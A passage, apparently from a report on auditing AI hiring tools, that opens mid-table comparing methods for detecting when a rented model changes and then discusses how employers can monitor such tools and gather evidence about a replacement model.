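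|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved updates | The model's owner | Past decisions, group data and the candidate models | Planned updates that would alter the audited gap | Secret updates and new kinds of applicants |
| Monitor decisions | The employer or other deployer | Decisions and group data, plus outcomes for error rates | Any lasting change that affects the measured gap | Brief changes, and gaps in very small groups |
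| Record versions | The model provider | The record for each response | Replacements that the provider reports | Unreported changes and new kinds of applicants |
| Test the model's identity | Usually only the vendor | Access to the model and a stored set of answers | Most replacements and some serving changes | Changes the test questions don't reveal, and new kinds of applicants |
| Prove the model's identity | The model provider | The published hash and a proof | Any change in the weights or settings the proof covers | Everything outside the proof, including new kinds of applicants |
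| Audit the class and repeat after changes | The model provider, for notice | Access to successive models | Announced replacements | Unannounced changes and new kinds of applicants |

For a hiring tool on a rented model, monitoring and identity tests are the most practical place to start because neither depends on the model provider. An identity test can detect a new model before it has assessed many people, and monitoring can detect a harmful change in applicants even when the model stays the same. Approved updates suit organisations that build their own models.

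An employer that detects a change quickly still has no evidence about the new model. Ceross and Zhu's paired comparison could supply some if the vendor has saved the old model's answers, and testing the new model on made-up CVs could reveal a large effect of names within hours. An audit of real applicants could take months, and in the meantime the employer would have to decide whether to keep using the tool.
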